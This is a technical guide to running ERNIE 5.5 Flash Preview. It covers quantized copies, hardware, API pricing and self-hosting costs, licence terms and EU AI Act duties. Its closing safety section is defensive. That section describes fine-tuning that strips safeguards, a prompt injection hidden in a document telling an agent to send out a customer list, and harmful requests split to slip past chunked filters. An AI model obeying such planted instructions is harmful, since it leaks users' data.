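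A 4-bit copy helps mainly by fitting in less memory. It may not speed up a single user's answers if everything except the experts stays in BF16, because the hardware would then read about 20 GB per token, compared with 14 GB for a copy entirely in FP8.

Two Sparks would process long prompts slowly. If together they sustained 100 trillion operations per second, which is an assumption, a 32K-token prompt would take 11 seconds and a million-token prompt 18 minutes. They would still be practical for someone who loads a document once and asks many questions about it, provided that prefix caching works.

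A single 128 GB machine would need a much smaller copy. With about 118 GB for the weights, each parameter could take at most

118 × 8 / 286 = 3.3 bits

including scale factors. Copies that small exist for other models, usually in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. This program runs models on ordinary computers and can divide the work between a processor and a GPU. But a GGUF file alone isn't enough, because llama.cpp also needs code for ERNIE's attention layers, multiple routers and other unusual parts. Support for ERNIE 5.5 Flash in llama.cpp is unconfirmed as of early December 2026, and anyone who comes across a GGUF copy should check which version of the program it requires.

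Other developers will probably produce their own 4-bit copies for the server engines, as Red Hat has already done for GLM-5.3-Flash using NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of FP4. These copies can differ from Baidu's in which layers they compress and whether they keep the drafter, so test results for one 4-bit copy don't necessarily apply to another.

### Huawei and Kunlun chips

Huawei's Ascend chips can run at least one comparable model, GLM-5.3-Flash. vLLM's guide to that model includes a setup with eight Ascend 950PR chips in one machine, using the vLLM Ascend add-on. Only tensor parallelism across all eight chips has passed testing. This support doesn't automatically extend to ERNIE, because someone has to write and test HCA code for the chip.

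The vLLM-Kunlun plugin runs vLLM on Baidu's own Kunlun chips, but its installation instructions use vLLM 0.11.0, and ERNIE 5.5 Flash needs 0.32.0 or newer. A Kunlun owner would therefore need either a newer version of the plugin or one to which Baidu has added the ERNIE 5.5 code separately.

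## Baidu's API speed and price, and the cost of self-hosting

During busy hours, Baidu's API costs 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens. Off-peak prices are half that, and a launch offer halves both peak and off-peak prices. By the estimates below, a rented server with eight H200 GPUs has to be busy about half the time to match the full busy-hour price on one-off requests, or all the time to match the discounted one. Self-hosting compares much better for agent work, because an agent resends its history at every step and Baidu may charge the full price for it each time.

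### The launch prices

| Yuan per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hours, list price | 2 | 8 |
| Off-peak, list price | 1 | 4 |
| Busy hours with the half-price offer | 1 | 4 |
| Off-peak with the half-price offer | 0.5 | 2 |

The list prices come from a launch notice by TMTPost (钛媒体), *百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布，总参数2800亿，支持100万token上下文*. They don't include the "limited-time 50% off" that the notice also mentions. The notice doesn't make this clear, but 雷峰网 gives 0.5 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output as the off-peak prices after the discount.

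The launch coverage omits when the offer ends, which hours count as off-peak, and whether repeated input is cheaper, all of which affect the bill. Until Baidu's price page or an invoice shows these terms, budgeting with the list prices is safest. The off-peak hours could matter a lot to users abroad. If they run from midnight to 8 a.m. in Beijing, for example, they cover 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. in New York in winter.

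A developer can check whether Baidu discounts repeated input by sending the same 100,000-token prompt twice within a few minutes and comparing the charges. At the busy-hour list price, each request costs about 0.20 yuan if the answer is short, so a discount on the second should be obvious.

### How fast the API is

雷峰网 reports that the API on Qianfan generates more than 200 tokens, or over 150 Chinese characters, per second for a single user. The figure probably comes from Baidu, and it is given without the prompt length, time of day or server load. At 200 tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer takes 50 seconds once the model has processed the prompt.

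The only outside measurement so far is a single run by TMTPost, in which generating a personality-test page took 136.88 seconds and about 46,000 tokens. The reviewer describes this as nearly 350 output tokens per second, but those figures give 336. The true output speed may have been lower, because the review doesn't make clear whether the 46,000 tokens include input. If the model worked in several steps and took its own code as input again each time, much of the total could be input. At 200 tokens per second, it would have written about 27,000 tokens, and the other 19,000 would be input. The test is consistent with Baidu's claim but doesn't show that the API is faster than that.

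Some of the speed comes from optimizations for Baidu's Kunlun P800 chips, which self-hosters may not be able to reuse on NVIDIA hardware. According to 雷峰网, an automated research system called ERNIE Evolve spent about 168 hours looking for these optimizations. It raised generation speed to 623.6 percent of the baseline in a setup designed for low latency. In deterministic inference, where the same input always gives the same output, throughput rose by a third with no loss of accuracy. 雷峰网 doesn't give the baseline speeds, and a sixfold gain is much easier to achieve from a slow baseline.

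TMTPost writes that few open models of this size can sustain at least 100 tokens per second. MiMo-V2-Flash is one that can. LMSYS measured it at about 150 tokens per second for each request on its own server. The launch coverage includes no comparable test of ERNIE against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash. A fair test would send the same prompts to each API at several times of day.

Speed matters most for long agent jobs. 雷峰网 reports that Baidu's video demonstrations took one to two hours each, with a median of about 170 tool calls, which works out at roughly 20 to 40 seconds per call. A faster model wouldn't shorten the part of that time spent waiting for the tools.

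### Prices of similar models

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, is almost the same size as ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. *Big DeepSeek price cut* (2026), a 3 June notice from the reseller APIYI, lists the DeepSeek model at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, in line with DeepSeek's official prices at the time. Novita AI, which hosts open models, lists the same prices and charges $0.028 per million cached input tokens.

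The figures below compare these with Baidu's prices at 7 yuan per dollar. VentureBeat lists the input price of ERNIE 5.0 in both currencies, which implies a rate of about 7.06, but that rate is a year old, so it is rounded here.

| Yuan per million tokens | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, busy hours, list price | 2.00 | Not stated | 8.00 |
| ERNIE, off-peak with the offer | 0.50 | Not stated | 2.00 |
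| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, June 2026 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.96 |

At the busy-hour list price, ERNIE costs twice as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash for input and four times as much for output. With both discounts, ERNIE costs half as much for input and about the same for output. 雷峰网 calls ERNIE's price fairly competitive for its size. That assessment is reasonable while the offer lasts but generous at full price.

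These are June prices for an older model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash may be priced differently, so their current prices are worth checking before choosing. The new model is cheaper than Baidu's earlier ERNIE 5.0, which cost 6 yuan per million input tokens, three times the new model's busy-hour price.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task. Tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. APIs also normally bill reasoning as output, and one model may write 5,000 tokens of it where another writes 20,000. The best comparison is each model's total bill for the same 20 or 30 tasks, divided by the number of usable results.

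### The bill for one long document

A document of one million tokens with a 10,000-token answer costs, at busy hours and list price,

1 × 2 + 0.01 × 8 = 2.08 yuan

or about $0.30. It costs 1.04 yuan with either the off-peak price or the offer, and 0.52 yuan with both. The same job on DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have cost 1.00 yuan in June. Input makes up 96 percent of ERNIE's bill, so asking for a shorter answer saves almost nothing.

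Ten separate questions with answers of that length would cost 20.80 yuan if each one resent the document at full price. They would cost 6.40 yuan if repeated input were charged at a fifth of the normal price, as on Novita AI. Asking all ten in one request would cost even less, though the model may answer each less carefully.

The test of reliable input length described earlier has the same problem. Without reuse, its roughly 200 million input tokens would cost 400 yuan at busy hours, or 100 yuan with both discounts.

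### The bill for a 50-turn agent task

An agent usually sends the entire conversation again at each turn, including every earlier tool result. The total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns:

total input = N × P + (a + r) × N × (N − 1) / 2

N is the number of turns, P is the length of the opening prompt, a is what the model writes per turn and r is what a tool returns. Suppose the opening prompt has 20,000 tokens, the model writes 1,000 tokens per turn and each tool result has 3,000. Over 50 turns, the input is

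50 × 20,000 + 4,000 × 1,225 = 5.9 million tokens

The model writes 50,000 tokens in total. Of the input tokens, 216,000 are new, and the other 5.68 million repeat tokens the API has already processed.

The bill depends mainly on the price of that repeated input. Novita AI charges a fifth of the normal input price for it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, half on DeepSeek-V3.2 and about a twelfth on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the table shows the bill at all three ratios, using Baidu's busy-hour list price.

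| Price of repeated input | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
| Full price | 12.20 yuan |
| One half | 6.52 yuan |
| One fifth | 3.11 yuan |
| One twelfth | 1.78 yuan |

The task would cost about 1.42 yuan on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Novita's discount for repeated input. On ERNIE, it would cost 3.05 yuan even with both of Baidu's discounts, if repeated input were charged at full price. For agents, the missing price for repeated input could matter more than the half-price offer.

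The difference is larger for longer tasks. Baidu's typical video job makes 170 tool calls. With that many turns, the same assumptions give 60.9 million input tokens and a bill of 123 yuan at full price, or 27 yuan if repeated input is charged at a fifth of that price. The full-price bill is ten times as large as before, for 3.4 times as many turns.

An agent can reduce the total by replacing old tool results with a short summary. But changing early text invalidates the prefix cache from that point on, so it is better to summarise every 20 or 30 turns than after every turn.

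### When a rented server breaks even

The break-even point for self-hosting is

tokens per hour = hourly server cost / API price per token

This example assumes each H200 rents for $3 per hour, or $24 (168 yuan) per hour for a server with eight. Rental prices vary a lot by provider and contract length, so an actual quote would give a better estimate. For comparison, SemiAnalysis' figures for Qwen 3.5 imply about $1.48 per hour for an AMD MI355X, which probably reflects the cost of owning the chip.

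Suppose that 90 percent of the tokens are new input and 10 percent are output, as when a model reads reports and writes short analyses. A million tokens of this mix cost

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.60 yuan

at busy hours, so the server has to process 168 / 2.60 = 65 million tokens per hour to pay for itself.

Whether it can do so depends on its speed. A rough estimate of capacity for this mix is 127 million tokens per hour, based on the earlier calculation of about 120,000 prompt tokens per second and the 4,800 output tokens per second that LMSYS measured for MiMo-V2-Flash. The prompt speed is optimistic for new software, but the output speed could be higher with more simultaneous requests than the 32 in that test.

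| API terms | Price per million tokens | Tokens per hour to break even | Share of estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hours, list price | 2.60 yuan | 65 million | 51% |
| Off-peak, or busy hours with the offer | 1.30 yuan | 129 million | 102% |
| Off-peak with the offer | 0.65 yuan | 258 million | 203% |

A server running at full capacity would process a million tokens for 1.32 yuan. At half capacity, the cost doubles to 2.64 yuan, slightly more than Baidu's highest price and twice the busy-hour price with the offer. At a quarter of capacity, it rises to 5.29 yuan. An office that uses the model eight hours a day on weekdays needs it for 24 percent of the week, so renting a server around the clock would cost more than using Baidu's API, even if the server ran at full capacity during every working hour.

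Developers with occasional large jobs can avoid the idle time by renting a server for a weekend and running it at full load. Keeping the weights on storage near the server saves a long download at the start of each rental.

Renting the server for 30 days costs about 121,000 yuan, so anyone whose monthly API bill is lower than that can't save money by renting it full-time. At the API's busy-hour list prices, 121,000 yuan pays for about 58,000 of the million-token documents above, or one every 45 seconds for the whole month.

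Agent tasks change the result because a self-hosted engine can keep the history in its cache without a charge for each reuse. If this works well with ERNIE's mixed cache, the server would process only 216,000 new tokens and generate 50,000 for the 50-turn task. That would take an estimated 12 seconds of the server's total capacity, so a full server could complete about 290 such tasks per hour at a cost of 0.57 yuan each.

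| API terms | API cost per task | Tasks per hour to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hours, repeats at full price | 12.20 yuan | 14 |
| Busy hours, repeats at a fifth | 3.11 yuan | 54 |
| Off-peak with the offer, repeats at full price | 3.05 yuan | 55 |
| Off-peak with the offer, repeats at a fifth | 0.78 yuan | 216 |

If Baidu charges full price for repeated input, a server running agents would match the busy-hour API price at only 5 percent of its estimated capacity. That estimate may be several times too high, because agents' histories grow well beyond the 64K tokens in LMSYS's test, but the server would still break even. If Baidu charges little for repeated input and both discounts apply, the server's cost advantage mostly disappears.

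### Staff time and reliability

These calculations leave out staff costs. If an engineer who costs $120,000 a year spends half their time on the server, that adds nearly $7 per hour, or 29 percent of the assumed rent. The first weeks will probably take more time than that. vLLM has a recipe for ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which helps start the model, but somebody still has to test long inputs, install updates and respond when the server fails at night.

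A single server also has no backup. Adding a second doubles the rent, and unless demand grows, each will sit idle more often. A cheaper option is to run the steady part of the workload on one server and send peaks to Baidu's API, which can also take over if the server fails. The developer first needs to check that the server and the API give similar answers, because Baidu may use a different number format or a newer version of the model. Confidential text that can't be sent to Baidu would have to wait until the server is running again.

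### Reasons to self-host other than price

For many organisations, the strongest reason to self-host is control over data. A hospital or law firm that may not send records to an outside company can't use Baidu's API for them at any price. Running the model on a rented server keeps the text away from Baidu but still puts it on another company's hardware. To keep the text from both companies, an organisation needs its own hardware.

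Customers can also use another company's API. The licence allows other companies to host the Preview, as Novita AI does with DeepSeek's models. A host in the customer's own country might satisfy rules on where data may go without the customer having to run a server. Competition between hosts could also push the price below Baidu's, although a host may use a more compressed copy of the model to save money.

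Fine-tuning is a good reason to self-host if the developer has a narrow task, plenty of examples and evidence that better prompts aren't enough. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model. Adjusting all 286 billion parameters with a common training method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 4.6 TB, which is more than 32 H200s can hold. Training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged could fit on eight H200s, at least with short texts. The developer also has to fine-tune again to benefit from a newer version of the model.

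A downloaded copy of the model doesn't change, which helps anyone who has to reproduce old results or has tested a long agent workflow in detail. The API offers less certainty, because when the preview ends, Baidu could switch it to a finished version that answers differently. A developer who only wants protection against such a change doesn't need to run a server yet. Saving the weights and a working copy of the engine costs little, and the developer can keep using the API until Baidu replaces the model.

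## Licence terms and legal duties

Baidu published the Preview's weights under Apache 2.0, so anyone may modify the model and use it commercially. Base comes with a separate agreement written by Baidu, which anyone planning to fine-tune it should read first. Neither checkpoint appears to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, which also requires training code and detailed information about the data. Pre-training took roughly 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

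### What Apache 2.0 allows and requires

The Apache Software Foundation published Apache 2.0 in 2004 for software. It gives everyone a permanent, worldwide and free right to copy, modify and distribute the work. It sets no limit on revenue or the number of users, has no list of forbidden uses and doesn't require anyone to publish their changes. A company can fine-tune the Preview on its own records, keep the new weights secret and charge for access to them. Because the right is irrevocable, existing users can keep using the Preview under Apache 2.0 even if Baidu releases a finished ERNIE 5.5 Flash under stricter terms.

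The licence has no clause about model output, so developers can use the Preview's answers to train another model. Some custom licences forbid this.

Most of the conditions apply only to people who pass the weights on. A company that fine-tunes the Preview on veterinary records and publishes the result has to:

- include a copy of Apache 2.0
- keep Baidu's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices
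- mark the files it changed
- pass on the attributions in Baidu's NOTICE file, if the repository has one.

Marking changes is awkward for weights because people don't read weight files directly. The header of each safetensors file can hold a short notice, and a clear statement in the model's README is common practice. The company can set its own terms for its version as long as it meets these conditions. If it offers the model only through an API, it isn't distributing the weights, so it has none of these duties.

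Apache 2.0 doesn't grant the right to use Baidu's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from. Describing a product as "VetNotes, fine-tuned from ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview" should be fine, but naming it "ERNIE Vet" could suggest that Baidu made or approved it.

### The patent clause and the missing warranty

Apache 2.0 includes a free licence to any Baidu patents that the company's contribution necessarily infringes. Without it, Baidu could let users copy the weights and then sue them over a patent on, say, ECHO. Users lose this patent licence if they claim in a lawsuit against anyone that the Preview itself infringes a patent, but not if they sue over an unrelated product.

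The clause covers only patents that Baidu has the right to license. HCA, MLA and DSA come from DeepSeek, and if DeepSeek has patents on them, Baidu can't give permission on its behalf. It is also unclear how a clause written for software applies to weights, because the weights are numbers and the inference engine carries out any patented method. A company concerned about this risk may want to ask a patent lawyer.

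Baidu provides the weights "as is", without any warranty, and the licence excludes nearly all liability for damage. If the model deletes a customer's files or a publisher sues over copied text, the operator can't expect Baidu to pay. Operators can offer their own customers stronger protection, but only at their own risk.

### The separate agreement for Base

Baidu licenses Base under its own ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0. ChinaTechNews called this an open-source licence, but TechNode reports that Apache 2.0 applies to the Preview and that Base has separate terms. Baidu licensed the ERNIE 4.5 series more permissively, applying Apache 2.0 even to a base model, according to Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*.

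The launch coverage gives the new agreement's name but not its limits on use, scale, naming or derivatives. Custom licences for other models show which clauses to look for. Baidu's agreement may contain all, some or none of these:

| Subject | Example from another model's licence | What it would mean for a Base user |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Llama 3.1 (Meta) has a list of prohibited uses, including military ones | Some customers may be off limits |
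| Scale | Llama 3.1 requires a separate licence for companies that had over 700 million monthly users at its release | Very large companies would need Baidu's consent |
| Naming | Models built on Llama 3.1 must have names that start with "Llama" | A fine-tuned model might need "ERNIE" in its name |
| Outputs | Llama 2 bars using its outputs to improve other language models | Base couldn't produce training data for a rival model |
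| Territory | HunyuanVideo (Tencent) excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | Users there would have no licence at all |

Users may also want to check whether Baidu can end or change the agreement, whether the terms carry over to fine-tuned versions, and which country's courts would hear a dispute. A right to terminate would be a serious problem for anyone who has spent months training on top of Base.

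Baidu can set different terms for two related models because it owns both, and a licence binds the people who receive a work, not its owner. Oracle, for example, offers the same MySQL database program under an open-source licence and a paid commercial one. The Preview was developed from Base, but Baidu released it as a whole under Apache 2.0, so people who download only the Preview shouldn't need to accept the agreement for Base.

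Combining Base and the Preview is riskier, because the agreement for Base may apply to the result even if most of it comes from the Preview. This includes averaging the two models' weights or training one on the other's answers.

Baidu's reasons for the stricter terms aren't public. The company may worry more about competitors using Base, since they could post-train it themselves and sell the result as their own model.

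For most fine-tuning projects, the Preview is the better starting point because it already follows instructions and company lawyers know its licence. Base makes more sense for research that compares training methods, or for projects where the Preview's trained behaviour would interfere. An unsure team can start with the Preview while a lawyer reads the agreement. If the team later switches to Base, it can reuse its training examples but must repeat the training.

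### Open weights and open source

Chinese outlets such as 紫牛新闻 call the Preview "officially open-sourced" in the AI industry's loose sense, meaning that its weights can be downloaded. Some companies call even models with limits on commercial use open source.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter one for AI. Its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, from October 2024, requires that anyone can use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer has to provide three things:

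| OSI requirement | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview |
|---|---|
| The parameters, under terms that allow all four freedoms | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| The complete code used to train and run the system | Code for running it, but apparently no training code |
| Enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | General descriptions only |

Baidu's description of the data is useful but far too general to meet the OSI's definition. It covers the types of documents and synthetic exercises, but anyone rebuilding the corpus would also need the sources, amounts and filtering rules. Baidu's collection on Hugging Face listed no dataset when Base came out.

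The OSI doesn't require developers to publish the data itself, and some free-software advocates consider its definition too weak for that reason. Neither the Preview nor Base meets even this definition, and Base's agreement may add restrictions that the OSI wouldn't accept.

You can run or fine-tune the Preview without the missing parts. They matter to people who want to find out whether the training data included a benchmark's answers, a particular author's books or personal records. Without the data, an auditor can only prompt the model and look for text it seems to have memorised. Researchers also can't repeat the pre-training to check Baidu's claims about the design.

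### The EU's partial exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and for the systems that people build with them. The rules for models have applied since August 2025. Their main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. For the Preview, that is Baidu. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, offering a model for download from a public repository counts as putting it on the market.

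The Act exempts providers of open models from some of these duties:

| Duty of the model's provider | Applies to an open model without systemic risk? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
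| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

To qualify, a model needs a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider also has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The OSI requires more, including the training code and detailed information about the data. The Preview probably qualifies. Baidu also sells API access, but an optional paid service shouldn't matter as long as the weights are free.

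Base's status depends on its licence agreement. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict a model to research, forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. If Baidu's agreement contains any of these restrictions, Baidu has to meet all five duties for Base.

A company that builds on the Preview may not receive the documentation that a closed model's provider would have to give it. It can still look for the copyright policy and the training summary, which Baidu must provide whether the model is open or closed. Baidu's release page for Base has no heading for either, though Baidu could have published them elsewhere.

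### How much computation the training took

The open-model exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Baidu hasn't published a total, but a standard formula gives a good estimate for pre-training:

6 × active parameters × training tokens = 6 × 14 billion × 33.5 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

The 6 counts the operations per parameter for each training token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to process the token, and about four are used to calculate how the parameter should change. The result is 28 percent of the threshold.

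The formula leaves out attention and ECHO's extra prediction. By the earlier estimates, attention would add about 39 percent if every training sequence were 128K tokens long, and ECHO adds about 8 percent. Even with both, the total is about 4.1 × 10²⁴.

Later training and the computation used to make synthetic data also count towards the threshold. These are the larger unknown for the Preview. Baidu reportedly used more than 14 million coding tasks in post-training. If the model attempted each one ten times, with 50,000 tokens per attempt (both invented numbers), it would have processed 7 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about 28 billion operations and training on it another 84 billion, so the tasks would have added about 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

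The Preview would cross the threshold only if everything after pre-training used about two and a half times as much computation as pre-training. That is unlikely because the Preview appeared six days after Base, though Baidu may have started post-training long before it published Base. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

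### When someone who modifies the model becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes the Preview could become the provider of a new model under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines set the dividing line at a third of the computation that went into the original:

2.8 × 10²⁴ / 3 ≈ 9.4 × 10²³ operations

That equals training all the active parameters on about 11 trillion tokens. A server with eight H200s, sustaining 4 quadrillion operations per second, would take more than seven years to do this. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, a large set of examples for a narrow task, takes 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 35 minutes on the same server. The fine-tuning run would have to be more than 100,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Counting Baidu's post-training would raise the threshold further.

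A company that crossed the threshold would have a provider's duties only for its own changes. For example, it would have to summarise the data it added. The threshold comes from guidelines that explain how the Commission interprets the law but don't bind the courts.

A clause on territory could have a larger effect than fine-tuning. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's licence and another company still builds the model into a product for the EU, that company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. Anyone who wants to use Base in Europe should check this clause first.

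### Duties for the finished product

Far more companies will have duties because of the systems they build with ERNIE. Under the AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, or builds one for its own staff, is that system's provider, even if it never changed the model. A company that uses ERNIE to rank job applicants would be running a high-risk system, for which the Act requires risk management, records, human oversight and accuracy testing. The open-model exemption doesn't remove these duties. The EU has been revising the start dates for high-risk systems, so developers should check the current ones.

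A public chatbot has lighter duties. Users must be told that they are talking to a machine unless it is obvious, and the provider must mark generated text in a form that software can detect. The weights don't add this mark by themselves. One way to add it is watermarking, which slightly changes how the engine chooses between likely tokens, so it needs to be tested with drafting turned on.

If prompts contain personal data, EU data protection law also applies, including to logs and saved caches. A hospital that runs the model on its own hardware still needs a legal basis for using patient records and a limit on how long it keeps them.

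Since August 2023, operators of generative AI services offered to the public in China have been responsible for the content those services generate. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A foreign company that offers an ERNIE chatbot to users in mainland China should get local legal advice before launch.

### Safety tests and safeguards

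As of early December 2026, Baidu doesn't appear to have published any safety tests or misuse safeguards for the weights. Its release page for Base has no section on safety. The model-card results that Local Model Watch reproduces for the Preview all measure how well it performs tasks. The public evidence therefore doesn't show how often the Preview helps with requests for malware or weapons, how easily users can talk it out of a refusal, or how often it follows instructions hidden in a web page.

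Base is the model before post-training, so it has not been trained to refuse anything. The Preview may well refuse some requests, but fine-tuning can make it less likely to do so. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened the safeguards too, though less. A company should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning.

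Any filters that Baidu runs around its API don't come with the weights, so anyone who runs the model for other people has to supply their own. A separate classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, can check both prompts and answers. How much work it creates depends on its error rates. If 100 of 100,000 daily requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would flag 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. More than nine out of ten alarms would be false. Blocking every flagged request would annoy users, and reviewing each for two minutes would take about 36 hours of work a day. The operator could block only the clearest cases automatically and review a sample of the rest.

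Very long inputs are harder to filter because most classifiers accept far fewer than a million tokens. The operator has to cut the text into overlapping pieces and check each one. A harmful request can still get through if each piece looks harmless on its own, so checking the model's answer matters more for long inputs.

For agents, limiting what the model can do is more reliable than filtering its input. A document might contain the instruction "Send the customer list to this address", and the model might follow it. It can't if its tools have no access to the list or can't send anything without a person's approval. Code the model writes should run in an isolated environment with no passwords and no open internet connection.

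The operator also needs logs that link each tool call to a user and a request, limits on how much one user can do, and a quick way to switch the service off. Testing the model before launch on a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts in each supported language would give a first estimate of how often it helps when it shouldn't and refuses when it should help. The prompts should include political topics, because China's rules require public AI services to follow official values, and this may have shaped the Preview's answers.
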